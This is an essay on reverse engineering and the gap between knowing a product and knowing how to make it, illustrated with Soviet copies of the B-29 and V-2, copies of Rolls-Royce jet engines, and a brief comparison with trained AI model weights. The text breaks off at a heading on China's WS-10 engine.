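# What a copied artifact reveals about the product and what it hides about the process

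## What inspecting a sample shows and what it cannot show

Reverse engineering is working out how an artifact is designed, and if possible how it is made, by studying it. Mechanics do it when they need a spare part that nobody sells any more, firms do it to rivals' products, and governments have done it to captured weapons. Engineers and scientists have tried it on bombers, jet engines, computer chips, medicines and, more recently, trained AI models. Some attempts went quickly and others took decades, and much of the variation comes from the difference between knowing what a product is and knowing how to make it.

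Product knowledge is knowledge of an artifact's shape, composition, layout and function. Process knowledge is knowledge of how people make and check the artifact, which covers the inputs, the steps and their order, the settings, the tests, and the tolerances (how far a dimension or property may vary before the part fails). Some process knowledge is written down, but some is tacit, meaning skill that people have not put into writing and often cannot. For example, an experienced machinist can hear a cut going wrong before any gauge registers it, but would struggle to write instructions for doing the same.

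Rockwell Graphic Systems sold printing presses to newspapers and gave every buyer assembly drawings, which show how the parts fit together. It also had "piece part drawings", which list materials, dimensions, tolerances and methods of manufacture, and it tried to restrict these to its own engineers and the machine shops that made its parts. In *Rockwell Graphic Systems, Incorporated v. DEV Industries, Incorporated*, the judge, Posner (1991), described the company's belief that a buyer could not discover how to make a part by inspecting it or taking it apart. Rockwell had an interest in claiming this, and the court had to rule on whether it had guarded the drawings carefully enough, not on whether a good engineer could have managed without them. Still, Rockwell's own suppliers worked from the piece part drawings, and they also brought skill in running a machine shop, which the drawings left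 out.

How much of this knowledge a person needs depends on what they want to do with the sample. To use a press, a printer needs to know how to operate and maintain it. Duplicating a sample means getting another working instance by any means, such as copying a computer file or buying a second press. Rebuilding it means making another instance from raw inputs, which requires knowledge of the production process. Improving it requires knowing why it was designed that way, including which features matter and which the designer could have changed without harm. People tend to treat duplicating and rebuilding physical goods as the same thing, because a factory is usually the only source of another copy.

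### What each kind of inspection returns

Measuring a sample shows its geometry. A coordinate measuring machine touches the part with a probe at many points and records the position of each, often to within a few thousandths of a millimeter. A CT scanner can map internal cavities without cutting the part open, though less precisely. Both methods give the dimensions of one part at the time of measurement, after any wear.

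Chemical analysis gives the percentage of each element in a sample. For metals, a common method is to strike a spark on the surface and measure the wavelengths of light that the vaporized atoms give off, since each element has its own. The percentages don't show whether the maker added an element on purpose or it came in with the scrap. They also don't show how the atoms are arranged, which greatly affects the hardness of steel. Two pieces of high-carbon steel with identical compositions can differ so much that one is soft enough to file and the other is hard enough to scratch glass.

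Investigators use microscopy to see how the material in a sample is arranged. A metallurgist cuts out a piece, polishes it, etches it with weak acid and looks at the grains and the phases within them. An electron microscope can show details at the scale of nanometers. Functional testing shows how the artifact behaves, such as the load at which a bar breaks or the fuel an engine burns at a given speed, but only under the conditions the tester thought to try. Several of these methods consume the sample, so someone with only one specimen has to decide which questions are worth destroying it for.

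### Tolerances, heat treatment, sequence and tests

A steel shaft that measures 19.98 mm across could have been made to many different tolerances. The drawing may have specified 20.00 ± 0.05 mm, which allows anything from 19.95 to 20.05 mm, or 19.98 ± 0.005 mm, which allows only 19.975 to 19.985 mm. Published standards narrow the possibilities but can still leave more than one. In the international system of fits, a 20 mm shaft of class h7, for parts that sit closely together, may measure 19.979 to 20.000 mm. One of class f7, for parts that turn freely on a film of oil, may measure 19.959 to 19.980 mm. This shaft satisfies both. A copier who chooses too tight a tolerance pays for grinding and scrap that the original maker never needed, while too loose a tolerance may result in shafts that seize or rattle.

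Measuring more samples gives only limited help in finding the limits the designer would accept. Suppose the factory's grinding machine turns out shafts that average 19.98 mm with a standard deviation of 0.0025 mm. Under the loose drawing, the nearer limit is twelve standard deviations away, so the factory practically never rejects a shaft. Under the tight drawing, the limits are two standard deviations to either side, and if the sizes follow a bell curve, the factory scraps about one shaft in 22. Scrapping those shafts narrows the spread of the accepted ones by about an eighth, a difference far too small to detect in a sample of ten. A copier who buys ten accepted shafts can therefore estimate the spread the factory achieved, but not the limits the designer would accept. To find which shaft sizes would work, the copier would have to analyze the whole mechanism, or make shafts of many sizes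 and run them until they fail. Either approach repeats much of the designer's work.

Heat treatment is only half hidden. A factory hardens steel by heating it until its crystal structure changes and then quenching it in oil or water. It then tempers the steel, reheating it to a lower temperature to give up some hardness for toughness. All this leaves traces in the metal's structure, and a metallurgist can readily tell a quenched and tempered steel from a slowly cooled one. The settings are harder to recover, because time and temperature trade off against each other. A standard rule of thumb, the Hollomon–Jaffe parameter, estimates the effect of tempering as

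*T* × (20 + log₁₀ *t*)

with *T* the temperature in kelvins and *t* the time in hours. One hour at 600 °C gives about 17,460. Ten hours at 558 °C gives the same figure, and the two parts come out about equally hard. A copier who has measured the hardness exactly still does not know which schedule the factory ran, or how far the furnace could drift before the foreman threw out the batch.

An investigator can usually work out only a partial order of steps, in which some must have come before others and the rest could have come at any point. Later steps tend to remove the marks of earlier ones, as when grinding removes the grooves left by a lathe. But plating on the inside wall of a hole, for example, shows that the hole was drilled before the part was plated.

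Tests are the most hidden, because a test usually leaves no mark on a part that passes. An ultrasonic scan for cracks doesn't change the metal, and neither does slipping a gauge over a shaft, though a hardness tester leaves a small dent and some inspectors stamp the parts they approve. The failed parts would be more informative, but the manufacturer scrapped them before they reached a customer. For the same reason, a sample gives little sign of yield, the share of items produced that work. A component from a line that discards one in ten can be identical to one from a line that discards nine in ten, though only the first line may be worth running.

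These gaps all exist because different processes can make the same product. Inspecting a sample can establish what the product is, within the error of the instruments, but not which process made it. To choose among the possible processes, the investigator needs information from outside the sample, such as industry practice, a supplier's catalog, a leaked drawing, or a former employee's account.

A fair objection is that this matters little, because a copier does not need the original process. Any process that could have produced the sample will do, and a well-equipped shop may find a better one than the original maker's. I think the objection is right but limited.

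The copier still has to find one process that works, and checking that it works requires the tolerances and tests that the sample does not show. The difficulty depends on the product, and only evidence about costs can establish how great it is.

### What firms report

Famous cases of copying are a poor guide to the usual cost, since people may remember them because they were difficult. Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first measurements from a broad group of firms in 1981. Mansfield later recounted in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that they obtained figures on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. Rivals had already imitated 34 of these, and the innovating firms supplied estimates for the other 14. On average, imitation cost about 65 percent of what the innovator had spent and took about 70 percent as long. The cost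 ratio varied widely, and for about half the products it was either below 40 percent or above 90 percent.

For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original innovation. Mansfield attributed a substantial share of these cases to the innovator's technological edge, which often came from long experience of developing and producing related goods. This know-how is process knowledge that patents do not disclose, and much of it is probably tacit. The 65 percent figure overstates the cost of lacking such knowledge, because it includes building plant and starting up marketing, which any newcomer has to pay for however much it knows.

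In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that rivals generally learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months, and learned the detailed nature and operation of a new product or process within about a year. Processes evidently do not stay secret for long. But inspection is only one way such knowledge gets out, and a rival who knows how a process operates may still be unable to run it well.

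In *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked 650 research managers in 130 lines of business to rate ways of learning about a rival's technology, and ways of protecting their own, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). Reverse engineering scored 4.83 for learning about new products and 4.07 for new processes. No other way of learning showed so large a gap. Hiring away the innovator's researchers scored 4.08 for products and 4.02 for processes, which makes sense if people carry both kinds of knowledge with them. Secrecy was rated less effective for protecting products (3.57) than processes (4.31). Levin and colleagues explained that firms want to sell new products and advertise their merits, while they can keep a process inside the factory.

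These gaps are moderate. A score of 4.07 is in the middle of the scale, so managers thought that products reveal a fair amount about how they are made. Their estimates of the cost and time needed to duplicate a rival's innovation were also very similar for products and processes. In 67 of 127 lines of business, managers estimated that duplicating a typical unpatented product would cost half the innovator's research spending or less; for a typical unpatented process, the number was 51. One likely reason for the similarity is that the survey's categories don't separate product knowledge from process knowledge, since anyone who duplicates a new product also has to work out how to make it.

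Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, reported how seven large chemical firms expected to exploit their research overseas in the first five years. For entirely new products, they planned to use foreign subsidiaries in 72 percent of projects and exports in 4 percent. For entirely new processes, the figures were 17 and 83 percent. Firms told him that it was much harder to determine whether a foreign company was illegally imitating a process than a product. An owner inspecting a rival's goods faces the same many-to-one problem as a copier, because the goods do not show whose method made them.

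The next big survey weakens the contrast. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, used a 1994 questionnaire in which 1,478 American research laboratories reported the percentage of their innovations that each form of protection had effectively protected. Secrecy scored almost the same for products (51.0 percent) as for processes (50.6 percent). It ranked first for processes only because the alternatives did worse there than for products. Lead time, the advantage of being first to market, fell from 52.8 percent for products to 38.4 percent for processes. For products, secrecy had risen from the bottom of the ranking in the earlier survey to share the top with lead time, and Cohen and colleagues did not know why.

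The two surveys used different scales and samples, so their scores cannot be compared directly. Some industries in the later survey still show the old pattern. Drug laboratories rated secrecy effective for 54 percent of products and 68 percent of processes, while machine tool makers showed the reverse, at 62 and 48 percent. Secrecy also protects a product in the months before it goes on sale, when rivals have no sample to inspect, so it can be valuable even for products that are easy to learn about afterward. The earlier survey's rating of reverse engineering is more direct evidence about inspection, and it supports the view that products are easier to learn about from a sample than processes are, by a margin that varies with the industry.

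Firms have to rely on secrecy, patents or speed partly because trade secret law generally lets people reverse engineer a product they obtained lawfully. IPWatchdog's *The Art of Reverse Engineering* explains that the US Defend Trade Secrets Act excludes reverse engineering from the "improper means" of acquiring a secret. Patents still apply, however, and a license or sales contract may forbid reverse engineering. Posner suggested that the law allows it because it exercises technical skills that society wants to encourage and because people should be free to take apart what they have bought.

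A trained AI model is a less familiar kind of artifact. The sort behind a chatbot is a very large calculation. Its architecture is the arrangement of the steps, and its weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine what it computes. Developers typically start from random weights and run a program that feeds in a huge body of text, the training data, and gradually adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. The training recipe is the mixture of data, the order of stages, the settings and the code they used. Some developers let anyone download the weights, and whoever has the file can read every number exactly, whereas no one can measure a shaft exactly. The data and the recipe often stay with the developer. The physical cases can help answer whether weights are therefore a product in the same sense as the shaft, open to inspection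 while the process that made them stays largely out of reach.

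## Soviet copies of the B-29 bomber and the V-2 rocket

Between 1945 and 1950 the Soviet Union copied two of the most advanced weapons of the Second World War. The Tu-4 was a copy of Boeing's B-29 Superfortress, the long-range American bomber that dropped the atomic bombs on Japan. The R-1 was a copy of the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, which its German designers called the A-4. Both projects had Stalin's backing and drew on the same war-damaged industry, but they began with different evidence. Soviet engineers had flyable B-29s but no help from Boeing. For the V-2, they had loose parts, pieces of factories, incomplete papers and several thousand German employees.

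### Taking a B-29 apart

The Soviet Union stayed neutral toward Japan until August 1945. When American bombers in trouble on raids against Japanese targets came down on Soviet territory, the government interned the crews for a time and kept the aircraft. It acquired four B-29s this way in 1944, after asking Washington for some without success. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) follows what happened to each. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29 and put it into production within two years. Tupolev's bureau dismantled the *General H. H. Arnold Special*, grounded *Ding Hao!* as a reference, kept *Ramp Tramp* flying, and took parts from *Cait Paomat II*, which had crashed.

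Using each bomber for a different purpose made sense. Once mechanics had taken one apart, they could no longer see how a cable ran through it or how two panels met, and they could not measure how it flew. They could check how the parts fit together on the grounded aircraft. The flying one provided performance data, and the crews who would test the copies practiced on it.

The order required the bureau to dismantle the bomber in the reverse of the sequence in which Boeing and its subcontractors had assembled it. This recovers a little knowledge of the process, since reversing a sequence that dismantles an aircraft without breaking anything gives one way to assemble it. It doesn't show how to make the pieces. Teams weighed, measured, photographed and described each piece, down to the fasteners, and analyzed its material. Draftsmen then drew the pieces in metric units.

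Many accounts of the Soviet copying of the B-29 include the number 105,000, but they disagree about whether it refers to parts or drawings. Some give it as the number of drawings and cite a January 2001 Associated Press report about research by the National Air and Space Museum. CBS News' *Piece By Piece*, which used Associated Press and Reuters material on the same research, says that the engineers measured and photographed about 105,000 parts and produced 40,000 detailed drawings. The figure therefore refers to parts, and the other version is probably a mistake in retelling. There would normally be fewer drawings than parts, because identical parts share one drawing.

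With several samples, the engineers also saw a feature they might have missed with only one. The four bombers came from two factories and belonged to three production versions. Only one had de-icing boots, the rubber strips that break ice off the edge of a wing, and the Tu-4 was to have them too.

### Sheet metal of the wrong thickness

American mills rolled aluminum sheet to thicknesses in fractions of an inch, but Soviet mills worked in metric sizes, and the Soviet industry could not convert its mills. For much of the bomber's skin and frame, the nearest Soviet sheet was slightly too thick or too thin.

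An example shows why this caused so much work. Suppose a panel is made of 0.064-inch (1.63 mm) sheet and the mill offers only 1.5 mm and 2.0 mm. The thicker sheet makes the panel 23 percent heavier. The thinner one makes it 8 percent lighter and 8 percent weaker in tension. But a thin panel under compression tends to fail by buckling, and the load at which a flat panel buckles rises with the cube of its thickness, so the thinner sheet buckles at a load about 21 percent lower. Whether that matters depends on the loads the panel carries in flight and on how much reserve strength Boeing's engineers had left. Examining the metal reveals neither, just as measuring a steel shaft doesn't reveal the range of sizes its designer allowed.

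Soviet engineers analyzed the strength each aluminum part needed and chose thicker or thinner sheet accordingly, because using the thicker sheet everywhere would have been safe but made the bomber too heavy. They also lowered the official Soviet strength margins, which spared them further redesign. The prototype weighed about 340 kg more than a B-29, a difference of less than 1 percent. To keep the weight that close, the engineers had to repeat much of Boeing's structural analysis, though they had the advantage of knowing that an aircraft of that weight could do the job.

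### What Soviet factories had to learn to make

Chemists could find out what an American alloy contained, but Soviet plants had to change their usual methods to produce it. Plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants were particularly difficult to make. Ingenium's *An American in Moscow*, an article from Canada's national science and technology museums, reports that in 1946 the Soviet government tried to buy wheels, tires and brake assemblies for the B-29. The attempt suggests that Soviet factories were finding these parts hard to make, though the government may only have wanted to save time.

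The electronics were even further from what Soviet industry produced. The B-29's pressurized cabin ruled out large openings for guns, so the gunners controlled their weapons remotely through General Electric analog computers. Soviet factories reproduced this system, including kinds of switches and components they had never made, and adapted the turrets to take 23 mm cannon instead of American machine guns.

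The Tu-4 used the Shvetsov ASh-73TK, a Soviet engine descended from an older Wright design, rather than a copy of the B-29's Wright R-3350. Soviet engine makers had held Wright licenses for years. Soviet factories had also built the Douglas DC-3 airliner under license since before the war, after converting the American drawings to metric sizes. Boeing gave no help with the B-29, but other American firms had already taught the Soviet industry a good deal about building aircraft of this general kind.

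For most of the rest, Stalin demanded an exact copy. Some suppliers wanted to use their own products, which were occasionally better than the American ones, but Tupolev generally refused. Engineers needed a high-ranking general's permission to use Soviet parachutes. This was partly out of fear that Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief, might take a harmless change for treason. The rule also made engineering sense, since changing one part can force changes to its neighbors. Copying nearly everything let hundreds of factories work at the same time without anyone needing to know why each part had its shape.

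According to CBS News, 900 factories and research institutes worked on the Soviet copy of the B-29, with people working 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week. They finished the design work in the first year and built aircraft in the second. Plant No. 22 in Kazan, which built the first aircraft, had to install templates, jigs and machine tools and teach thousands of workers new skills. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Soviet Union spent more on the copy than on any of its earlier aviation projects, as the United States had on the original.

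The first Tu-4 flew on May 19, 1947, about 23 months after Stalin's order. The B-29 first flew about 25 months after the American order for prototypes in August 1940. The comparison is rough because Boeing had studied the design before it got the order, and it flew a prototype first, whereas the first Tu-4 came off a production line. Still, having a finished example to copy saved less time than one might expect.

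Copying saved more time when compared with the realistic alternative, a Soviet design. Tupolev's own bomber was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment. Ingenium reports that the air force did not expect a Soviet heavy bomber in service until the early 1950s. The Tu-4 was in large-scale service by 1949, and the Soviet Union had built 847 when production ended in 1952.

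Like the B-29, the Tu-4 suffered from engine fires and propeller failures. Vladimir Rigmant, director of the Tupolev Museum, told an audience in 2001, "Our engines caught on fire as well as the American ones." The Tu-4 used a Soviet engine, so the fires cannot simply have been copied with the rest of the design. They look more like the early troubles of any large new piston engine, and Soviet engineers eventually solved the overheating.

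### Restoring the V-2 in Germany

American troops reached the main V-2 factory, the underground Mittelwerk near Nordhausen, before the Soviets did and removed about a hundred finished rockets. More than 500 leading German rocket engineers, including Wernher von Braun, surrendered to the United States. When the Soviets took over the area in July 1945, they found the plant mostly abandoned and key documents gone, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*.

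Soviet teams copying the V-2 had more than a sample rocket to work from. The factory contained many rocket parts, and the engine test stand at nearby Lehesten was almost untouched. American soldiers had lent Soviet troops a launching manual and left them a training rocket. A Soviet team found an archive in Prague, but it held only an incomplete technical description without general drawings. Most of the key documents on flight control were missing, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Soviet rocket research in Germany after World War II*.

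The Soviets hired Germans to help fill the gaps in their knowledge of the V-2. In early 1946 they set up the Institute Nordhausen to restore the rocket's documents and restart its production. By October it employed 733 Soviet specialists and between 5,000 and 7,000 Germans. A joint team reconstructed the design documents in German and then translated them into Russian.

The great majority of these Germans had never worked on the V-2. At the assembly plant in Kleinbodungen, 277 of the 330 German employees were mechanics and other workers, and another 23 were draftsmen. They brought general industrial skill. Far fewer had detailed knowledge of the rocket, and the most important of these was Helmut Gröttrup, an expert on its flight control system, who came over from the Western side in September 1945.

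Gröttrup could tell the Soviets where the rocket's subcontractors were, and he put them in touch with other specialists worth recruiting. He also wrote an engineering history of Peenemünde, the German development center, covering the technical problems its engineers had to solve. The Soviets could hardly have learned this from the hardware.

Boris Chertok, one of the Soviet engineers in charge of the control system, recalls a quarrel over the main difficulty in *The Institute Nordhausen*, a chapter of his memoir *Rockets and People*. His colleague Nikolai Pilyugin told Sergei Korolev, who would later lead the R-1 project, that any Soviet aircraft factory could rivet the rocket's body as well as the Germans. But Pilyugin said the Soviets did not know how to make the instruments, and even with copies of them would still have to learn how to control the flight. He was defending his own specialty,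 but the test launches largely supported his view.

### Making the rocket from Soviet materials

In October 1946 the Soviet authorities deported about 300 German rocket specialists to the Soviet Union, where the work continued. Stalin authorized production of the R-1 the following April. Its designers had to use Soviet materials and components, but in the second volume of *Rockets and People* Chertok counted 232 German materials, 131 of which had no adequate Soviet equivalent. In 1947 Soviet industry could replace only 32 of the 86 kinds of steel with steels of similar properties. It could match 21 of the 59 non-ferrous metals and 48 of the 87 non-metallic materials, such as rubber, seals, insulation and plastics.

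Chertok considered the non-metals the most difficult materials, although Soviet industry could match a larger share of them than of the metals. One likely reason is that an engineer who lacks the right steel can often use a stronger one, or a thicker piece of a weaker one. But a seal in a V-2's oxygen line has to stay tight at about −183 °C, and a thicker seal does not help if the rubber turns brittle. The metals were also difficult. Zak explains in *R-1 rocket* that German firms had developed most of the alloys in the design, and the Soviets had to recreate the processes for producing them.

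A review of Chertok's second volume, on the website Fourmilab, remarks that copying foreign technology may be harder than developing it from scratch. The list of materials shows how this can happen. A designer who starts from scratch can choose materials that local industry already makes, while a copier has to reproduce materials chosen to suit another country's mills and chemical plants, or show that substitutes will do.

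Different bureaus were responsible for the engine, the guidance and the launch equipment, and Korolev also had to get them to cooperate. He created a Council of Chief Designers, an informal body in which the bureau heads could work together.

### The flights of 1947 and 1948

The first launches used German hardware. Some of the rockets came assembled from Germany, and a factory at Podlipki, near Moscow, assembled the others. Anatoly Zak's *Tests of the A-4 rocket in Kapustin Yar* describes the first two flights from the new test range near Stalingrad. On October 18, 1947, a rocket flew 206.7 km, strayed about 30 km to the left and apparently broke up before it hit the ground. The Soviets still counted the flight as a success. Two days later, the control system failed on the second rocket, which came down 181 km from its target.

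Gröttrup was at the range and sent for two colleagues from Podlipki, who solved the problem within days. According to Chertok, vibration was creating electrical noise that masked the signal from a gyroscope, and a filter fixed it. The Soviet engineers had a complete V-2 in front of them, but they lacked the Germans' experience of how its control system could go wrong.

The Soviet series of eleven V-2 launches ended on November 13 with two good flights, one landing 80 meters from the target point and the other 700 meters from the target area. RussianSpaceWeb counts five successes, one failure and five partial successes, most of which landed outside the target area. German crews had achieved roughly the same reliability during the war. The Soviets could now assemble and use the V-2, but they had not yet built one from raw materials.

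The R-1, the Soviet copy of the V-2, was first launched in mid-September 1948. Its control system failed and it flew 50 degrees off course. The second launch also failed, but on October 10 the third rocket reached the target area, 288 km away. Zak reports that the factory delivered twelve rockets that autumn and that crews launched nine, of which seven hit their targets, which would mean that every launch after the first two succeeded.

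In another version, six of ten rockets failed to leave the pad. Both versions could be partly true if crews repaired and retried some of the rockets that would not start, but the totals do not match. The accounts agree better about what followed. After a year of repairs and design changes, the Soviets launched a second series of twenty in autumn 1949. All twenty left the pad, and eighteen reached their targets. The R-1 entered service with the Soviet Army on November 28, 1950.

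The Soviet copy of the V-2 still had a serious fault. Between 10 and 20 percent of the rockets broke up as they fell back through the atmosphere, and V-2s had done the same in German service. Soviet engineers did not find the cause until 1954. Heat was vaporizing some of the explosive, and the pressure ruptured the warhead's casing before the warhead blew up. Unlike the engine fires on the Tu-4, this fault seems to have come from the original design.

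### What took the place of the original process

The Soviet copy of the V-2 took longer than the copy of the B-29, even though the V-2 project had more help. The Tu-4, the B-29 copy, first flew 23 months after the order to copy the bomber. The R-1, the V-2 copy, first flew 28 months after the decree of May 1946 that called for a Soviet V-2, and Soviet engineers had already been working in Germany for about ten months when the decree was issued.

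This comparison doesn't show that the German staff made little difference, because the two projects also differed in how complete the samples were and, above all, in how much relevant knowledge Soviet industry already had. The Soviet Union had led the world in large bombers in the 1930s. It was also ahead in small solid-fuel artillery rockets, but before 1945 no Allied country had built a rocket with more than 1.5 metric tons of thrust, and the V-2's motor produced about 25. The gap between a product and what the copier's factories can already make may matter more than the quality of the sample.

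The Germans contributed most in the first two years, when the Soviets were restoring documents, tracing suppliers and learning how the control system behaved. Afterward the Soviets largely shut them out of Soviet missile work. Zak believes that at least some Germans attended the R-1 trials in 1948, though according to other accounts none did. Either way, Soviet engineers were by then running the project themselves. They could probably have reached that point without Gröttrup and his colleagues, but they would have had to discover many of the same faults by launching and losing rockets.

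The Tu-4 and the R-1 show that missing process knowledge need not stop a copier, though the Tu-4 is often presented as proof of a broader claim, that a determined state can copy whatever it captures. The Soviets never fully recovered Boeing's methods, and for many materials in the R-1 they had to develop their own. Where the sample did not show how to make a part, some Soviet factory or institute found a way that was good enough. This work took up a large share of the country's best engineering for several years.

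But there are reasons to think these two successes were not typical. The economic historian Mark Harrison (2000) argues in *New postwar branches of defence industry (1)* that successful imitation needs explaining as much as invention does. He cites the historian Ulrich Albrecht, who found that adapting imported technology to Soviet conditions usually took a major research effort, and that copying without adaptation usually failed. Albrecht preferred to call the practice "add-on" engineering. The term suits the Tu-4, whose builders used a Soviet engine and recalculated the structure around Soviet sheet metal. The two-year deadline would have been much harder to meet if they had also had to copy the Wright engine.

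Copying the bomber and the rocket also taught Soviet suppliers to make new alloys, instruments and electronics, which they could then make for later designs. By 1949 Korolev's engineers had a missile, the R-2, that carried the same payload about twice as far as the R-1. Its warhead separated from the rest of the rocket, which ended the explosions on reentry.

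## Copying jet engines from the Nene to the WS-10

The builders of the Tu-4 could use a Soviet engine instead of copying the B-29's, but designers of Soviet jet fighters had no adequate substitute. In 1946 they were using copies of wartime German engines that wore out within a few tens of hours, and a new Soviet design, the Lyulka TR-1, had disappointed. So the Soviet Union bought jet engines from Rolls-Royce and copied them without a license. China later paid for a license to build a newer Rolls-Royce engine, the Spey, and received machine tools and training with it. China reportedly drew on Russian and Western engines for its own WS-10, which now powers many of its fighters.

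### Why turbine blades are hard to copy

A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas through a turbine, a wheel of small blades that drives the compressor. The blades have to stay strong while spinning in gas hot enough to soften most metals. At the Nene's top speed of 12,300 revolutions per minute, each gram of metal 25 cm from the axis pulls outward as hard as a 42-kilogram weight.

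Hot metal under a steady load creeps, meaning that it stretches slowly and permanently, even if the load is far too small to break it at once. A blade that creeps too far scrapes the casing around it or snaps. Engineers estimate how long a part will last with the Larson–Miller parameter, which is the tempering formula with the hours in the furnace replaced by the hours a part survives under a given load. A blade that lasts 1,000 hours at 850 °C lasts only about 400 at 870 °C under the same load. Copied blades that run slightly hotter than the originals, perhaps because the cooling air flows less freely, can therefore lose more than half their life.

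Nickel alloys resist creep much better when they contain some aluminum and titanium. These combine with part of the nickel to form microscopic particles that make it harder for atoms to slip past one another and let the metal stretch. The maker controls the size and spacing of the particles by heat treatment. A long soak not far below the melting point dissolves them, and one or more cooler soaks let them form again. If the first soak is too cool, coarse particles remain, and if it is a few tens of degrees too hot, parts of the alloy begin to melt.

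Casting matters too, because ordinary metal consists of many small crystals, or grains, which slide past each other at high temperature. Makers of the most advanced blades avoid this by casting each blade as a single crystal. They pour the alloy into a ceramic mold and slowly draw the mold out of the furnace, so the metal solidifies from the bottom up. A narrow spiral passage at the bottom lets only one crystal grow into the blade. A ceramic core inside the mold keeps the cooling channels open. Afterward, workers cut off the metal that solidified in the spiral, dissolve the core, drill fine cooling holes and coat the surface against heat and corrosion.

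An investigator with a finished blade can measure its composition, find the direction of its crystal with X-rays, map its channels in a CT scanner and see the layers of its coating under a microscope. The pattern left by solidification also gives a rough idea of how fast the metal cooled. But the spiral and the core are gone, and it is hard to tell what the mold was made of, how long each soak lasted or how many castings the factory rejected. If the blade has run in an engine, heat has also altered the particles the investigator most needs to measure.

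### Buying the Nene

In the spring of 1946 Moscow ordered two types of Rolls-Royce engine, the Nene and the smaller Derwent. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Comet Affair*, the order came as a surprise, but the British felt safe selling because Rolls-Royce was already working on more powerful engines and expected to stay several steps ahead of any customer.

According to *Turbojet engines RD-500, RD-45* (Placha Hetman, 2020), a Soviet delegation that included the fighter designer Artem Mikoyan and the engine designer Vladimir Klimov toured British plants in December 1946. In February 1947, before any engine had left Britain, the Soviet government secretly decided to copy both the Derwent and the Nene. The first ten Derwents left in March. Another 20 arrived in November along with 15 Nenes, though other counts of the Nenes run as high as 40.

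Accounts also differ on how the Soviet Union got the technical documentation. According to the Polish Aviation Museum's *Klimow RD-500*, it came with the engines, whereas Placha Hetman writes that Soviet intelligence obtained it. Both may be right, since a seller normally supplies operating and maintenance manuals but keeps the manufacturing drawings.

In a popular story, one of the Soviet visitors wore soft-soled shoes to pick up metal shavings from a Rolls-Royce factory floor, so that chemists in Moscow could identify the alloy in the blades. The story is best treated as an anecdote, since Placha Hetman lists the plants the delegation visited but does not mention it. Shavings would have added little anyway, because the Soviets were about to own dozens of engines, blades included.

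Analyzing the alloy was the easier part. The British blades used Nimonic 80, an alloy of nickel and chromium with small additions of titanium and aluminum. Soviet metallurgists found a substitute, KhN 80T, that was about as strong at high temperature but crept much faster. The difference would have been easy to miss at first, because a strength test takes minutes and a creep test can take hundreds of hours.

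The consequences are best documented for the RD-500, the Soviet copy of the Derwent, which first ran on December 31, 1947. Its combustion chambers cracked because the fuel burned unevenly, a problem Placha Hetman attributes to Soviet changes to the fuel system. Engineers had fixed this by September 1948, when the engine passed a 100-hour state test. In service, however, the blades stretched and damaged the turbines, and the engines rarely lasted the declared 100 hours between overhauls. A factory can pick its best blades for a test engine but not for every production engine, and inspectors were rejecting more than 30 percent of the blade castings.

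The Soviet factories learned quickly. Building one RD-500 took 20,000 hours of labor in 1947, 7,900 by November 1948 and about 4,700 by March 1949.

The RD-45, the copy of the Nene, had the same problems at first. It was the engine for Mikoyan's MiG-15, the fighter that later fought American jets over Korea. Placha Hetman writes that the MiG-15 first flew with an RD-45 on December 30, 1947. An imported Nene seems more likely, since the copy of the Derwent did not run until the next day.

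Klimov's engineers then enlarged the combustion chambers and the turbine and reportedly came closer to matching the British metal. Their new engine, the VK-1, produced about 19 percent more thrust than the Nene. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Russian VK-1 Jet* calls it essentially an improved Nene. By about 1950 it had replaced the RD-500 in production, some three years after the Soviets decided to copy the Nene. In 1955 they sold Poland a license for the RD-45, although they had never paid Rolls-Royce for the right to make the engines it sold them.

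The Nene that the Soviets copied was a fairly simple engine, with a single compressor wheel, a single turbine stage and solid blades without cooling channels. Expected service lives were also short. The Derwents that Rolls-Royce sold ran only about 125 hours between overhauls, so a copy that lasted less than 100 hours was still usable in a fighter.

### A license for the Spey

China's attempt to build the Spey looked easier because Rolls-Royce was willing to teach. *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development* (Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano, 2019) describes the agreement that the Xian Aero-Engine Company signed in 1975 for the Spey Mk 202, which powered British Phantom fighters. The Spey is a turbofan, an engine that sends part of its air around the hot core to save fuel. Xian acquired lathes, milling and broaching machines and test equipment,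 and sent 400 engineers and workers to Britain for short courses. The company was to assemble only ten engines, six from Rolls-Royce kits and four from parts it had made itself.

The Chinese side thought it could copy the engine by taking apart and examining a few examples. It kept Rolls-Royce's advisers out of the production halls, and Chinese engineers instead visited them in their hotels to ask questions. This baffled the advisers, who pointed out that mastering an engine depends on producing it in series. They had a good case, because an adviser who can't watch the work can answer only the questions that engineers think to ask, and those miss much of the tacit knowledge. Making four sets of parts also gave the factory very little practice, whereas Soviet workers had cut the labor needed to build an RD-500 by three quarters over their first one or two hundred engines.

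In 1980 Xian proposed developing a new version of the Spey with Rolls-Royce, which declined because it saw no market for the engine. The two firms set up a joint venture for civil engine parts in 1996, and in 2001 Rolls-Royce sold China another 90 reconditioned Speys. China certified its own version, the WS-9 Qinling, in 2003 and started serial production in the late 2000s. *Powering Proliferation* (Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues) instead dates the original Spey sale to 1976 and homegrown production to 2013. It adds that people had expected homegrown production to take about ten years, but by either set of dates it took more than thirty.

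Missing know-how explains only part of the delay. Cheung and colleagues also blame a lack of money and political support. Nuclear weapons and missiles had priority for resources, and the Cultural Revolution had disrupted the aviation industry. An earlier Chinese jet engine, the WP-6, received 150 million yuan over 20 years, about 5 percent of what a comparable Western program cost. The JH-7, the attack aircraft that would use the Spey, did not fly until 1988, so for years Xian had little reason to build the engine in quantity.

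The shortage of experienced people lasted longer. The Soviet Union trained Chinese engine specialists in the 1950s but stopped when the two countries fell out in 1960. Cheung and colleagues cite a Chinese article reporting that in 2010 the Chinese Academy of Engineering had only five aircraft engine experts, most of them retired.

### The WS-10

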